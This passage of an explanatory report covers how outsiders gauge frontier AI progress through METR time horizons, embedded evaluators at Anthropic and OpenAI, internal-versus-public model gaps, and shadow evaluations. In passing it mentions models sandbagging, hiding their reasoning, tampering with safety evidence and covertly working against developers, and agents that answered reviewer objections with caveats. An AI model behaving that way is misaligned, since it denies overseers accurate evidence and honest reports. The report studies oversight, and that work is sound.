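| OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a slightly different set of tasks | under 1 h |

For other possible errors, METR relied on statements from OpenAI, which it did not verify but assumed to be true for its assessment.

| What OpenAI told METR | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| It had not suppressed relevant abilities, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | The measured horizon is not a large underestimate |
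| It had not directly trained the model to hide its reasoning | Reading the model's reasoning could reveal deliberate underperformance |
| The results fitted the growth in training compute, and it knew of no evidence against them | The model is an ordinary step on the trend |
| It did not rely on the model for critical safety work | The model had no easy chance to tamper with evidence |
| Confidential facts about METR's forecasting assumptions | No OpenAI model would pass 20 hours within six months |

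If some of these statements were wrong, the agent's measured horizon in METR's scaffold would still be 2 hours 42 minutes, but the conclusions about the model's best performance and the next six months would be in doubt. For example, if OpenAI had failed to mention an internal tool that halved the model's errors per step, the horizon with that tool would double to 5 hours 24 minutes by the earlier arithmetic. That is still inside the confidence interval.

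The forecast would double too. METR combined the horizon with a range of plausible growth rates and took a value near the top of the results as its worst case, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Doubling it gives almost 27 hours, well above the 20 hours on which METR based its conclusion.

GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about six and a half hours, far below the worst case. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the forecast did not cover, reached at least 16 hours in March. The comparison is loose because METR had by then moved to its enlarged task suite, a change that alone had raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half.

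OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR writes that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that rested on confidential information. METR asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What embedded evaluators have changed

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and publish the terms of their access.

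The first arrangements followed in October and November.

| Company | Evaluator | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, six staff | Risk assessments, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six staff for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
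| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor for it |
| OpenAI | Transluce, six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training |

Evaluators have gained some rights that METR lacked in 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can question these redactions publicly without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential to its agreement with OpenAI.

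The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another limit, that Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

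These assignments concern risk, and none requires the evaluator to work out how much pre-training, reinforcement learning or scaffolds contributed to the gains of agents. For anyone trying to explain those gains, this matters more than the conditions of the assignments. METR has no access to model architecture at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company can't share publicly.

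The deepest published assessment so far, METR's study of research at Anthropic, began in August, before the September commitments. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw internal measures of efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute in many areas, and records of which staff contributed to which gains. An outsider would need facts much like these to estimate how much each input contributed to progress.

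Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's heavy redactions of the study in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

METR's judgement became much more specific when it could draw on Anthropic's internal data. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. In its assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed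 the company's early-warning threshold. The public has to take part of the basis for this later judgement on trust.

Inside access left much uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including other companies' models in the analysis lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

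### Released models as a stand-in for the best ones

Outsiders usually treat the best released model as the state of the art because anyone can test it, but this misses models that developers restrict or have not released. In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and METR, which tested an early version in March, published the result in May. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Outsiders can check the mathematics, but not how many attempts failed, how much computing power each manuscript took, or how good the model is at other tasks.

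Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns forced OpenAI to abandon the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The best public Astra model therefore did not change for about eleven weeks, from early September until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Even METR's latest large set of capability tests, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers only public models.

Estimates of the gap in months are rare. In its forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assumed that OpenAI may have been using an equally capable model for 60 days before the release. METR chose that number before OpenAI had told it anything about the gap. OpenAI later supplied confidential information, but METR couldn't publish the true figure.

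Anthropic's internal scores allow a second estimate. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The Chinese news article *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the last of them, Model 4, scored 178.6 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The public Claude Opus 5.5 scored 174.5. If a point on Anthropic's index is about equal to a point on Epoch's, where leading models have gained roughly 15 points a year, the 4.1-point lead represents a little over three months of progress. It would represent less than two months if Anthropic is now moving 1.9 times as fast as that.

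Both estimates point to a gap of around two or three months, though each covers one company at one moment. The effect on time horizons depends on the doubling time:

internal horizon = public horizon × 2^(gap / doubling time)

If the gap is two months and the horizon doubles every four months, the internal model's horizon is 1.4 times the public one. If the gap is three months and the horizon doubles every 89 days, METR's fastest doubling time, the internal horizon is about twice as long. A public horizon of 16 hours would then correspond to an internal horizon of about 23 to 32 hours.

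This covers only the difference between models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the companies can also run their agents with far more computing power than outsiders can, so they get more from the same model.

The best public model can also depend on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* separates Epoch's index by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. At 15 points a year, that three-point gap is more than two months of progress. An outsider who picks the wrong public model for a subject can therefore be as far behind as one who ignores the unreleased models.

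### Open-weight models as a guide to closed ones

Open-weight models give outsiders a second stand-in, and one whose workings they can examine. Mozilla estimated from METR's data that these models reach a given time horizon about four months after closed ones, while the Singapore Consensus put the lag at 3 to 12 months. The lag is measured against released closed models, so adding two or three months to Mozilla's figure for the unreleased ones puts open-weight models six or seven months behind the true frontier. If horizons double every four months, the best agents inside the companies can do tasks about three times as long as open-weight models can.

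Outsiders can't reliably use an open model's recipe to infer how a closed model was trained. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same as Claude Opus 5 on the DeepSWE tasks, and outsiders can estimate how much computing power the DeepSeek model's pre-training took, but Anthropic didn't necessarily use a similar amount. If algorithms become 2 to 6 times as efficient each year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, a developer who arrives four months later needs only about 55% to 80% as much computing power for the same result. A later developer can also train on a stronger model's output, and so benefit from the work another developer did to find those abilities.

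The scores are also less equal than they look, because DeepSeek's figure comes from the scaffold that suited its model best. The lag also varies by skill, with DeepSeek's model trailing further on expert scientific work than on coding.

An open model shows that one particular recipe is enough to reach a certain score, but a closed model with the same score may have reached it in a different way.

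### Predicting one benchmark from others

METR's measurements take time, so impatient outsiders have tried to predict them. In February 2026, shortly after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, a writer on a public forum estimated both models' time horizons from their other scores. He extended Epoch's index with four newer benchmarks and fitted it again, which gave each model a capability score C. He then fitted a line to eight earlier models that METR had measured:

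log(time horizon) = a + b × C

The line gives a predicted horizon for any new model with a capability score. It placed Opus 4.6 far ahead, mainly because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The writer distrusted this and used his judgement to adjust both predictions. He also asked his followers on social media for their predictions.

| Model | Followers' average | Writer's own estimate | METR's figure |
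|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 h | 8.7 h | 12.0 h |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.7 h | 8.25 h | 6.5 h |

The writer's two estimates were close to METR's figures on average, with a geometric mean of 8.5 hours against METR's 8.8. But he underestimated the gap between the models, predicting that Opus would be about 5% ahead when METR's figure for it was 84% higher. His followers ranked the two models in the wrong order.

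The uncertainty in METR's own figures accounts for little of this error. METR explains that much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models in a similar way. The ratio between two models' horizons is therefore more reliable than either horizon alone.

The prediction was off partly because the two companies had published different scores. The models shared only one recent benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and were two points apart on it. The writer suspected each company of reporting the tests on which its model did best. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a few days later with a longer list of results, the fitted difficulty of two benchmarks shifted, and GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. This took the prediction further from METR's result, although his initial, unadjusted calculation had correctly put Opus 4.6 well ahead.

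### Giving agents unpublished research questions

The methods described so far depend on tasks that software can score. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of model use and additional computing power to answer the questions and write their own papers. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. These researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results.

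The human reviewers rejected both papers. The researchers then spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' records to find out why. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Software that reviewed their drafts raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

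Two failures are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time, and two failures are statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate as high as 78%. The records are stronger evidence than the verdicts, because similar mistakes appeared in both runs.

The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and that they recruited co-authors with other views. The co-authors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just got stuck on their first ideas.

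Several of the failures might come from the scaffold rather than the model. A reader of the essay pointed out that the surrounding software can track a budget, decide when to stop exploring and call for reviews. The gains from Rodionov's scripted restarts make this plausible. Without a second scaffold, shadow evaluations can't separate the model's performance from the scaffold's, and neither can most other tests of agents. They also use publicly available models, so their results are always a little out of date.

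The method is useful to outsiders because it tests the judgement that automatic scoring leaves out. Its estimate is probably too low, because the scaffold, the reviewers' preferences and the age of the models all push it down.

### How much of the forecasting error comes from secrecy

Forecasters build on these estimates and have often been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

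Secrecy about unreleased models can explain only a small part of an error like that. The results that exceeded the experts' forecasts were public scores. Seeing every unreleased model would have given the experts two or three months' warning, which would have helped little with a forecast made years ahead.

A wrong growth rate throws off a forecast more than ignoring internal models does. If a forecaster expects time horizons to double every seven months and they double every four, the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and about 6 after two. Ignoring internal models makes an estimate too low by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and that error grows only if the gap between internal and public models grows.

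Public data showed the faster rate for much of this period, but many people missed it. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) describes how major newspapers were reporting a slowdown around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The top score on SWE-bench had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. OpenAI had published o3's results, but ordinary users saw little difference because they seldom ask a chatbot to repair software or answer PhD-level questions.

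Secrecy matters more when the rate of progress changes. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at METR, had expected AI to speed up Anthropic's progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, but METR's inside study estimated around two. Greenblatt follows the public evidence more closely than almost anyone, so using that evidence better would probably not have closed the gap. Secrecy about methods may also have hidden the cause of earlier changes. The companies knew in 2024 how cheaply they could expand reinforcement learning, while outsiders had to infer it from later scores.

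Outsiders have also overestimated agents, if Naam is right that METR's chart misleads people about real work. He doesn't blame the forecasters who relied on it, because they built their models before OpenAI and Google had published data on how agents perform inside the companies. Missing data would then explain more of this overestimate than of the underestimates, since only the companies could see how often their agents failed at ordinary research tasks.
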